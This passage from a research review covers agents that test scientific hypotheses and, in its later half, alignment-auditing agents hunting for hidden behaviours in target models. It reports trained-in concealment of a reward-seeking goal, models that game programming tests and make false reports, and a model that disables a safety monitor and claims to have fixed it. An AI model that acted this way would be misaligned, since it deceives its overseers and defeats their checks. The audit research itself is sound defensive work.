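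Two other studies suggest this is a real possibility. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on single answers can leave models repeating themselves when they get another turn. Training with "try again" as the only feedback improved success over several turns by 14%, though it didn't include a hypothesis-testing game. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models wrote programs and retried when they failed. Retrying without seeing the failed program gave the best results for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and was statistically tied for best at 7 billion. The content of the error messages made no detectable difference.

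A fairer test of the mathematics result would be to give both models six fresh attempts with no history of earlier attempts. If the trained model still led by the same margin, its advantage would have little to do with how it responds to being wrong.

### Why prompts can matter when scaffolds don't

These gains in the number game came from prompts that included advice on which tests to run. Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better scaffolds alone can't repair how agents reason, and in their study the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success. But their two scaffolds differed in how a model expresses its actions, and neither included advice on which tests to run, so their conclusion may not conflict with these gains.

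Ríos-García and colleagues did try a stronger kind of help, starting agents with steps from earlier successful runs. One or two steps improved results on predicting material properties, but on spectra, ions and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. Because those steps showed an agent what to do in one particular task, the study doesn't show whether a general instruction such as "try the opposite" would help.

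A small share of variance is also compatible with a useful effect. In Jhaveri and colleagues' results, the choice among the three prompts accounts for about 18% of the variance in success rates among the six thinking models. Across all eleven models it accounts for under 4%, because the models differ so much in ability and Dual-Goal helped some while hurting others. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that prompts hardly matter, even though they raised the thinking models' success by 12 to 15 percentage points. (Ríos-García and colleagues calculated their shares differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.)

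Other changes to what a model reads can have large effects. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents analysed data that researchers had altered to support the opposite conclusion. On ten tasks about genes, agents followed the altered evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless labels. The labels probably stopped the agents from relying on what they remembered about each gene, though the labels also removed other clues from the names.

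Prompts and training that change which tests a model chooses don't give it knowledge it lacks. An agent that can't interpret a spectrum won't identify the molecule just because it tests the opposite of its last idea. Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to train models on the reasoning process itself, and the fine-tuning on number triples is a small example of that. Jhaveri and colleagues leave the effect of this fine-tuning on scientific research for future work.

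## Research procedures that force a hypothesis to face refutation

A prompt can advise a model to run better tests, but the model still makes every decision. A research procedure can assign some of those decisions to software, which can choose the test, add up the evidence, or block a conclusion that no recorded result supports.

### Letting software choose the test

Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used expected information gain to choose tests of rules that a language model had thought of. Their main task was a version of the board game Zendo, in which a hidden rule separates scenes made of coloured blocks into those that follow it and those that don't. The player sees one scene that follows the rule, tests seven more, and then has to classify eight new scenes. The procedure needs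 only the first scene and a language model:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes rules in plain English, and GPT-3.5 translates them into code, so that software can work out what each rule predicts for any scene.
2. The software gives each rule a weight, which is higher for rules that fit the results so far and for shorter rules.
3. The model suggests scenes that would support or refute each rule.
4. The software calculates the expected information gain of each scene and tests the best one.
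5. The model rewrites the rules that fit worst, and the cycle repeats.

The software uses the output, a weighted list of rules, to classify the new scenes. Guessing would score 4 out of 8. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the test while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| Who chose the tests | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The language model | 4.72 |
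| A random generator | 5.84 |
| Expected information gain | 6.55 |

The model's own choices of scene were worse than random ones. Choosing by information gain worked equally well whether the model or a random generator proposed the ten candidate scenes, so the benefit came from the calculation, and the model's useful contribution was the list of rules.

Calculation also beats models newer than GPT-4 Turbo. In the chemistry benchmark in *Beyond Accuracy*, a program that simulated every candidate mechanism and chose experiments by approximate information gain beat all ten language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers told nine of the models to follow four explicit reasoning steps, the models' written predictions scored higher on average, but no model's accuracy at identifying the mechanism changed by a statistically significant amount (the changes ranged from −5.5 to +4.5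 percentage points).

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, ran a similar comparison on biology questions, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain cancer cell line. Models could choose from sixteen related experiments and saw the published results of an experiment only after choosing it. The researchers trained an open-weight model, Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities, and used it to calculate which experiment to reveal first. That experiment gained 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a model to choose, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A random choice gained 0.023 bits. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to choose directly, so its training in judging evidence had not taught it to choose informative experiments.

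This comparison probably favors the calculation, because Ibis0's beliefs also determined how many bits each choice gained. Igoe and colleagues also measured how quickly belief in the right answer rose. On that measure, the calculation needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than asking Opus 5.

The calculation also depends on good probabilities. On these questions, the probabilities from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not significantly better than answering 50% every time, and both models changed their beliefs too much in response to new evidence. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) takes its probabilities from the language model, so errors like these could lead to poor tests.

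### When the true rule isn't on the list

In the chemistry benchmark, the true mechanism is always one of the 20 candidates. In real research it may not be, which is the main weakness of choosing tests by information gain.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) treats poor predictions as a sign that its list of equations is missing something. Software fits the equations to the data, and when the best one predicts poorly, it prompts GPT-5.6 Luna for more. In one run on reaction rates, this happened at steps 6 and 15, and an equation added at step 15 sharply reduced the error. The software can also shorten the list when one equation seems to be the best, but Murphy notes that this may discard an equation that would have become useful later.

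In the Blicket game, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answer fitted every result, so checking for bad predictions would not have exposed the error. A safer rule is to ask for new hypotheses even when the current ones fit. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) do this after every experiment, showing Claude Opus 5.5 where the existing equations mispredict the results. In one run, the true equation was not among the initial candidates, but it was added at the ninth observation and became the leading candidate. The method had the lowest final prediction error on all four benchmarks tested, but it can find the right equation only if the model proposes it at some point.

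They also tested whether software should choose the final equation instead of the model. Given 12 equations that always included the true one, Opus 5.5 picked it in 79.3% of runs and a Bayesian calculation in 84.8%. The calculation was far better on one benchmark (63.0% against 18.5%) but worse on another (78.6% against 90.0%), so using it in place of the model's choice doesn't always help.

### Multiplying evidence across tests

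Expected information gain ranks tests, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. It takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, a collection of datasets, and a maximum acceptable rate of false confirmations, which the researchers set at 10%.

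POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis* that the claimed relationship doesn't exist. One agent designs a test from the names and descriptions of the data, without seeing the data themselves. A language model then checks whether the test is relevant. If it is, a second agent writes the analysis in Python and reports a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no relationship. Software turns the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. If the product reaches 10, POPPER declares the original hypothesis validated. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a limit of three or five tests depending on the benchmark.

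An *e-value* is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds, staking everything each time. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, so the chance of having ten dollars or more is at most 10%. A higher chance would push the average above one dollar.

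POPPER's conversion is

e = 1 / (2√p).

When the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of e over that range is 1. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Smaller p-values raise the product and larger ones lower it.

Suppose the first two tests give p-values of 0.04 and 0.01. The e-values are 2.5 and 5, and their product is 12.5, which passes the threshold of 10. If a third test gave p = 1, its e-value of 0.5 would halve the product to 6.25.

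POPPER would stop at 12.5 without running the third test. Its error guarantee allows this because, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the running product ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however many tests it runs. By contrast, an agent that ran up to five independent tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.10 would have a 41% chance of a false confirmation (1 − 0.9⁵). The guarantee requires that the decision to stop depend only on the results so far, and that no disappointing result be left out of the product.

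One published example tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The first test gave p = 1, the second gave 0.0088, the third failed to run, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The final product was 30.78, about half of what the three p-values should give. Counting the failed test as p = 1, a cautious choice, would explain the difference.

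### Measured error and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from six fields in the DiscoveryBench collection, and on genes that may regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the datasets' columns. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that POPPER validated. These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Benchmark | False confirmations | False confirmations without the relevance check | Power |
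|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 13.4% | 63.8% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 59.1% |

The error rates are near or below the 10% target, but they depend on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The mathematical guarantee requires a valid p-value from a test fixed before anyone looks at the data, but the second agent sometimes chooses its statistical method after inspecting the data. Shuffling columns is also a fairly weak check, because it should remove real correlations that have a cause other than the hypothesized one, and these are a common source of false conclusions in actual data.

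Even with a 10% error rate, most of the hypotheses POPPER validates can be false if few of those it tests are true. Suppose an agent proposes 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. With 60% power and a 10% error rate, POPPER would validate 6 of the true ones and 9 of the 90 false ones. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest that agents testing many ideas use stricter thresholds, or related methods that limit the share of false discoveries.

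### Whether controlled tests are severe

POPPER emphasizes falsification but never tries to refute the agent's own hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts a significant result, so the tests are positive tests. If they all fail, POPPER treats the hypothesis as "unvalidated", not false.

Positive tests can still be severe, and POPPER rarely accepts a false hypothesis when the only alternative is that there is no relationship. Other alternatives are harder to exclude. The second ZAP70 test checked whether the gene's activity correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. Two genes can be active in the same tissues without either regulating the other, so even a correlation with a very small p-value is weak evidence of regulation.

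The error guarantee formally excludes such tests because it assumes that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is also true. If ZAP70 doesn't regulate interleukin-2 but the two still correlate, that assumption is false and the 10% limit no longer applies. Deciding whether a test meets the assumption takes judgement about biology, which POPPER leaves to the relevance check. The model doing the check rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters.

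Tests can also be too weak to find a relationship that exists. Weak tests reduce statistical power but don't raise the false positive rate, because an agent that ran only useless tests would almost never validate a hypothesis. Among 128 failed runs, 28.1% involved ineffective tests and 17.2% involved tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis. Error control limits how often chance results lead to a false confirmation, but someone still has to design tests severe enough to refute a false hypothesis.

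### Recording every change of belief

POPPER keeps a running total for one hypothesis, while a research project usually has many that change as it goes on. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, designed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP) to keep track of them. The input is a research question, and the agent uses its ordinary tools along with a permanent log:

1. The agent records a hypothesis, something it predicts, and a starting belief between 0 and 1, with reasons.
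2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis as evidence.
3. It states a new belief and explains the change. The software rejects any change that has no evidence attached.
4. It can mark the hypothesis as supported if its belief is at least 0.8, or refuted if its belief is at most 0.2. If it can't test the hypothesis further, it can mark it as dormant and give a reason.
5. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if they already have evidence or a verdict.

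HEP produces a final report and the full history of every hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi tried it with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors, and why. In one case, the agent gave an electronic explanation a starting belief of 0.50 and refuted it after its belief fell to 0.14. The agent then proposed a refined version with a starting belief of 0.58 and refuted that too, after its belief fell to 0.18.

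They compared three HEP runs on one of the questions with three runs of an agent that made and revised plans but didn't use the protocol. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Both agents moved from a test to recording evidence about equally often (61% of the time for the planning agent and 58% with HEP). After recording evidence, the agent with HEP went on to update its beliefs 78% of the time, and it went from a belief update to a verdict 40% of the time. The planning agent usually went from evidence to another test or hypothesis.

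These figures are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they seem. The researchers automatically count a belief update whenever attached evidence changes a belief in HEP, and the planning agent had no equivalent tool. They also didn't measure whether HEP led to more accurate answers. The comparison does show that the HEP agent used the protocol and left a record that someone else can check.

A complete record can still consist of weak tests. The agent with the broken classifier could attach its five runs with the new schedule one by one as evidence for raising its belief from 0.5 to 0.9, then mark its hypothesis as supported. But the results would be just as likely if the new data had caused the drop. HEP has the agent state what its hypothesis predicts, but not how likely that result would be under the best rival hypothesis.

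The HEP records contain a possible sign of this problem. Every hypothesis with a starting belief above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high starting beliefs only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. The support threshold of 0.8 offers little protection against weak tests, because merged hypotheses had an average starting belief of 0.81. A typical one could pass even if its tests didn't raise the agent's belief at all.

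The agent also decides whether a computed result is trustworthy enough to change a belief, and how large the change should be. It could therefore dismiss unwelcome results as unreliable, as the agent with the isopropyl ester did. But HEP keeps uncertified results in the log, so an auditor could check whether the agent rejects contrary results more often than favourable ones. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a separate agent or an automatic check certify the evidence.

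### The falsification-first standard

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a rule for what researchers should publish, rather than a piece of software. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A coding agent can run each program against tests, and every failure rules out a wrong program.
2. An agent that only analyses existing data has no such check. It can keep changing its statistical methods, but ruling out large groups of explanations takes new experiments.
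3. Agents make analyses so cheap that they can keep trying until one looks publishable, and readers never see the rest.
4. Agents make attempts at refutation equally cheap, so leaving them out is hard to excuse.

Fa and Culjak conclude that any claim an agent helps draw from existing data should come with the best available attempt to refute it. Readers should treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. The procedure starts with a finished claim and returns it with the checks it passed or failed. Fa and Culjak also want journals to require a runnable copy of the analysis, so that reviewers can have their own agents try to refute its conclusions.

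They illustrate the third premise with two agents that analysed the same US health survey. They asked one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first agent found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant relationship (p = 0.855).

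The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. In the same units, the second agent's estimate is +0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. The example still shows that an agent can produce the conclusion it was asked for. In POPPER's calculation, a p-value of 0.0006 converts to an e-value of about 20, which is enough to validate the claim in one step, but the conversion isn't valid if the agent searched for a low p-value.

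Fa and Culjak call a check adversarial if it should overturn a conclusion that is an artefact of confounding (a third factor that affects both variables), biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of method. In the vitamin D case, an agent could check whether the link disappears among people who get similar amounts of exercise. A stronger test would be a trial that randomly assigns vitamin D supplements, where a confounder and a real effect would produce different results. The agent has to run the check, not just write a critique. This is close to requiring a severe test, and it addresses what POPPER and HEP leave open. Fa and Culjak criticise POPPER for having run only on existing data.

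### Cost and the risk of losing true ideas

The most obvious objection to the standard is its cost, and the second and fourth premises make this objection hard to answer. Agents can produce refutations almost for free by reanalyzing old data, but Fa and Culjak themselves argue that only new experiments can settle much. A trial of vitamin D supplements, for example, is expensive no matter who designs it. Fa and Culjak hope that automated laboratories will eventually close this gap in cost.

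The objection is weaker when the experiment is itself a computation. The agent with the broken classifier needed one training run with the old schedule, which would have cost no more than each of its five runs with the new one. Requiring an agent to try every plausible refutation would still be unreasonable for very large training runs. It would be better to choose which refutations to try by expected information gain per dollar.

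The other objection is that an agent looking for failures will find some even when the claim is true. If a true claim is tested with ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The risk is greater if the critic can choose its method after seeing the data. The second vitamin D agent produced a "failure" with an estimate too imprecise to refute the claim.

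A fair standard would therefore hold refutations to the same rules as confirmations. The critic should choose its check in advance, report every check it ran, and show that the check could have detected the claimed effect. One failed check should normally lead to a repeat, as it did for the molecular biologists Dunbar observed.

Keeping rejected ideas where an agent can find them again also helps. HEP keeps hypotheses that an agent can't yet test by labeling them dormant, and Yuh and colleagues' software periodically reconsiders equations it has dropped. POPPER has no such step. It failed to validate about 40% of the true hypotheses in its benchmarks, so an agent that deleted every unvalidated idea would lose those true hypotheses.

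## How auditing agents form and test suspicions about a model

Agents also run experiments on other language models. In an *alignment audit*, an investigator looks for behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as telling users what they want to hear or pursuing a hidden goal. Audits take a lot of researchers' time, so Anthropic has built agents to help with them.

An audit follows the same loop as other experiments. An investigator agent examines a target model to test the hypothesis H, "this model has behaviour Q". It tests H through conversations with the target model and other probes, then writes a report.

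### Testing a suspicion

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 target models with hidden behaviours for agents to find. Some targets give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else, while others flatter every user.

Suppose an investigator agent poses as an Anthropic researcher, submits a poor research plan and gets warm praise. If the agent suspects that the target flatters everyone, but the target favours only Anthropic researchers, the hypothesis is too broad. A positive test with a user from elsewhere will expose the error, because that user will get ordinary criticism for the same plan. If the agent suspects favouritism but the target flatters everyone, the hypothesis is too narrow. Praise for any plan from an Anthropic researcher will seem to support it, and only a negative test with some other user can refute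 it.

An auditing agent usually has a harder start than the agent with the broken classifier, which had a drop in accuracy to explain. In an audit, nothing may have visibly gone wrong, so the agent has to notice something odd before it has a hypothesis to test.

The target may also hide its behaviour, which weakens the most obvious test, asking about it. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often targets revealed their behaviour when prompted to confess. In figures from March 2026, targets that had learned their behaviour from documents confessed about 51% of the time, which fell to about 2% after further training against confessing. Assume that a model without the behaviour never confesses, and that the agent starts out 50% confident that the target has it. A denial should lower that confidence to 33% (0.49 / 1.49) if the target hasn't had the further training, but only to 49.5% (0.98 /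 1.98) if it has, so the agent should find the second denial barely reassuring.

### An agent that fixates on early ideas

Researchers can check whether auditing works by running an *auditing game*, in which one team gives a model a known problem and others try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one with four teams of people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even where the reward models were wrong. It had also learned not to reveal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden goal.

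The goal is hard to find because an investigator sees only the behavior it causes. The researchers told the target model about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. According to Anthropic, the other five served to check what the model had learned. Exploiting those five as well would suggest that it pursues high scores in general, rather than having learned 47 separate habits.

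In July 2025, Anthropic introduced an investigator agent that plays this auditing game on its own. It can talk to the target model, search the target's training data and use tools that examine the target's internal activity. In one example, the agent used one of these internal tools and hypothesized that the target recommends bottled water too often. It then tested the hypothesis and wrote "BINGO!" when it found that the target did.

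The test was a good way to check whether the target recommends bottled water. But if the habit is a symptom of the hidden goal, the hypothesis is much too narrow, and further questions about drinks will keep confirming it. The same problem occurs with the hypothesis "increasing by two" in Wason's puzzle. To avoid it, the agent has to look for oddities unrelated to water and ask what they have in common.

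Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Anthropic reports that the agent struggled with fixating on early hypotheses. It may have favoured its own ideas, but poor memory could also explain this. Anthropic also found that its agents had trouble keeping track of long investigations, and an agent that has lost its notes on other possibilities may return to its first idea because it has nothing else to work on. Better memory would help with lost notes but not with a bias towards the agent's own ideas.

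The 13% may also be flattering, because Anthropic developed its agents on the same game that it used to test them.

### What pooling has to do

Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports, according to notes for a reading group by Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. If each report has a 13% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

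1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which seems reasonable because each starts afresh on the same target. The pooled agent did much better than a single run, but much worse than it would have if it had always recognised a correct report. With perfect recognition, about four runs would have been enough to reach its 42%.

Recognising a correct report is difficult because, on average, only 1.3 of the ten reports are right. When any are right, about half the time only one is. A majority vote would therefore succeed in fewer than one case in a thousand. Even choosing the most common answer could fail if several agents fixated on the same wrong idea.

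The outer agent needs some other way to compare the reports, such as testing the points where their explanations disagree. It could also combine them. If one report describes the bottled water and another the chocolate, neither contains the answer, but together they may suggest it. The outer agent can therefore succeed even when all ten reports are wrong, so we can't infer from the 42% how often it recognised a right one.

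Some of the gain from ten runs may come from the extra work. Boyer says a single run takes three to eight hours, so ten take 30 to 80 hours in total. A single agent with that much time would be a useful comparison, though it would gain little if it spent the extra hours on its first idea. Fresh starts are a crude but sensible remedy for fixation because they give the audit several different first ideas.

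Pooling can also discard important evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) audited five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of these to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. When a user asked one of the three to fix a crashing safety monitor, the model made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

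An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Its summaries and scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage. But its overall report and its average scores each identified only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts correctly classified all five models within two hours.

Rare sabotage barely changes an average score. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 conversations contain clear sabotage and score 10, while the others score 2 for minor oddities. The average is 2.08, compared with 2 for a model that never sabotages anything. An auditor looking for rare behaviour therefore has to look at the extremes, as the human did. However, even a harmless model has a highest-scoring transcript, so the auditor also needs to know how alarming a harmless model's highest-scoring transcript normally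 is.

The amount of material has since grown. In 2026, the independent evaluator METR investigated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The hack left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI agents analyse the evidence and was still unsure whether it could trust their reports. People can read only a small part of a record this large, so they depend on agents to decide which findings reach them.

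### When somebody else supplies the hypothesis

Anthropic's second agent, the *evaluation agent*, did far better than 13%, but it had an easier job because researchers described the behaviour to it. The agent writes and runs a set of tests to measure that behaviour. In 88% of runs, the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which Boyer lists as self-promotion, cheating on programming tests and deliberately doing poor research.

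The gap between 88% and 13% fits the idea that coming up with a hypothesis is harder than testing it. It doesn't measure how much harder, because the evaluation agent's targets had their behaviours written into their instructions, whereas the other agent's target got its hidden goal from training.

Even a small hint can misdirect an agent's tests. Some versions of the evaluation agent received an example prompt that sometimes brought out the behaviour, and according to Boyer this made the results worse. This may be because the agent wrote tests too similar to the example, which would cover only part of the behaviour.

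The third agent doesn't commit to any one hypothesis. It holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, each based on an instruction that suggests something to look for. In Boyer's account, it tried each of 255 instructions twice and kept the 60 most concerning conversations. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours. Because the instructions are fixed in advance, an early discovery can't redirect the rest of the audit. But the agent can easily miss a behaviour that none of the instructions brings out, and a person still has to read the conversations and work out what they have in common.

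### How leads from another tool steered the tests

Sheshadri and colleagues' results show in more detail how a lead affects an investigation. Their 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each of 14 behaviours appears in four targets. These four differ in whether the model learned the behaviour from example conversations or from documents about it, and in how the researchers then trained the model not to confess.

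The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best ones of December 2026. It can always chat with the target and write the target's instructions, and in most settings it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses and succeeds if a language model judges that any of them matches the hidden behaviour. It audits each target 16 times in each setting, for 896 runs per setting.

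One of the extra tools was the output of another auditing program. The program had held conversations with the target based on 106 starting instructions and kept the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could read summaries and full transcripts of these. The table shows how often the investigator then found the hidden behaviour.

| Targets | Chat only | Chat and summaries |
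|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| The four that defer to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| The four that withhold information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The evidence for an overall fall is fairly weak. The fall amounts to about 41 runs out of 896, which would be only just significant if all the runs were independent, and runs on the same target are not. The changes for single behaviours are proportionally much larger. The summaries led to 24 more successes with the deferential targets and 23 fewer with the animal-welfare targets, and these changes nearly cancel out in the average.

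Agents that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents without them. The 25,000-token limit excludes tool output, so reading the summaries did not directly count against it. The agents probably ran fewer probes because they treated the summaries as a substitute for much of their own testing.

An agent that runs fewer probes is more likely to miss a behaviour that appears only occasionally. If a behaviour shows up in 5% of probes, the chance of seeing it at least once is 79% with 30 independent probes and 40% with 10.

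The summaries also changed what the agents looked for. In half of the runs where the agent read summaries, it used its probes to test hypotheses taken from them, such as that the target was trying to preserve itself. Agents without summaries almost never raised that idea. Self-preservation isn't one of the 14 behaviours, though the starting instructions mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage, which brings it to mind.

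The agent's mistake was to let the leads replace its own exploration. Testing a borrowed hypothesis is reasonable, since leads are often right and the agent could not know which behaviours were on the list. It may have found something real, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove other odd behaviours that Llama already had. The agents also needed to allow for how the program had chosen its 50 conversations. Any model would have 50 that looked more concerning than the rest, so their existence was not evidence of a hidden behaviour.

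A similar problem occurred with a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions, and agents spent their time investigating them. The agents' success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone.

Better leads helped the agent. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the target, and in eight when it also had a tool that listed concepts active inside the target, including AI governance and criticism of government. The list indicated which subject to ask about, though the agent still had to choose the right questions.

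### Rising enthusiasm mistaken for sycophancy

A good lead doesn't help if the agent misreads it. One of the 14 behaviours is to become drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The summaries for targets with this behaviour described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy, a tendency to please users by agreeing with them or praising them, and missed the behaviour.

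An auditing agent can understandably mistake a model's enthusiasm for sycophancy, because sycophantic models often sound enthusiastic too. If a user discusses a business idea for ten turns, either trait would predict warm replies, so an agent that suspects sycophancy learns almost nothing by repeating this positive test.

Other tests would separate the two explanations. The agent could ask for ten unit conversions in a row, which would give the target nothing to agree with or praise. If the target is sycophantic, its tone should stay much the same, but if it follows the true rule and grows more excited as the conversation goes on, its tenth answer should be far more excited than its first. The agent could also open a conversation with a false statement and see whether the target corrects it. A sycophantic model would tend to agree, but one that only grows more excited should have no trouble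 disagreeing.

To think of either test, the agent has to consider rising enthusiasm as a separate behaviour. "Sycophancy" is a familiar label, and the agent may have thought of it first for the same reason that models prefer "any" rules in the Blicket game. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one among many possibilities.

Targets that cheat on programming problems are another example. When they can't solve a problem, they write code that returns the tests' expected answers and present it as a complete solution. An internal tool revealed concepts such as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A target can answer these without cheating, so its answers would be much the same whether or not it had the behaviour.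 A severe test would be to give the target a problem with no correct solution and a few tests for its code to pass.

### Good tools that agents use badly

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked, without using an investigator agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check gave the agent little or no help, a mismatch they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

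This is partly because agents don't use the tools enough. One simple tool makes the target continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which can reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation. Agents never used this tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Another tool lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply. It is most useful when the target would normally avoid those words, but agents often chose an opening the target would probably have used anyway. The reply is then about the same as it would have been without the tool, so the agent learns nothing extra.

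Sheshadri and colleagues built expanded versions of these tools, in which a second language model writes many varied inputs, runs them all on the target and returns the results. The agent can give this second model a hint about what to try. The agent succeeded in about 35% of runs with the basic versions, no better than with chat alone, and in 52% to 58% with the expanded versions.

This is the best evidence that the investigator explored too little on its own, because the basic and expanded tools give access to the same kinds of information. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the expanded tools also add a good deal of computation through the second model, whose writing doesn't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. The gains also came mostly from targets that had learned their behaviour from documents. For the most difficult targets, which had learned from example conversations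 and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, since more exploration doesn't help much if the probes still fail to bring out the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A stronger investigator might use the basic tools better, but the results with Haiku 4.5 can't show how much better.

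### Counting positive tests in an audit

These studies show that auditing agents can fixate on early ideas, use their probes on borrowed hypotheses and explore too little. Neither Anthropic nor Sheshadri and colleagues measured what share of the agents' tests were positive. That share can't be inferred from how long an agent stays with an idea, because an agent could pursue sycophancy for a whole audit while running good negative tests of it, or move through twenty ideas and run only positive tests of each.

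At least some audits include negative tests. For the targets that favour Anthropic researchers, one of the expanded tools made the target write messages as if it were the user, and many of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent the idea to compare how the target treats people from different AI companies. A message from someone at another company is a negative test of the hypothesis that the target favours Anthropic researchers, and the ordinary reply it receives helps show where the behaviour stops. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such target and 14 of 16 on another.

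Counting positive and negative tests would be harder in an audit than in a number puzzle. Many early probes, such as "tell me about yourself", don't test any particular hypothesis, so an evaluator would have to leave them out. A vague hypothesis such as "the target is sycophantic" doesn't clearly predict anything about a request for a soup recipe, so the evaluator can't call that request positive or negative until the agent has said what it expects.

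Some of the necessary records may already exist. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues described in March 2026 kept a log of its observations and a running list of behaviours it suspected. An evaluator could compare each probe with the suspicions listed when the agent ran it.

Researchers could use the same records to test the effect of leads directly. They could give some agents a true lead, others a false one and the rest none, all with the same number of probes. If agents with a false lead mostly asked questions that would reveal the behaviour if the lead were true, and took longer than the others to try anything else, that would be much clearer evidence of biased search than a lower success rate.

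## What an audit must compare before reaching a verdict

When a target model behaves as an auditing agent predicted, the agent still needs two comparisons before it can reach a verdict. It must test cases where its suspicion predicts nothing unusual, to find out where the behaviour stops. It must also check how often ordinary models do the same thing given the same prompt.

### Where the behaviour stops

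The five relations between H and R apply to audits. The table uses the example of an invented target that flatters anyone who shares creative writing and treats everyone else normally.

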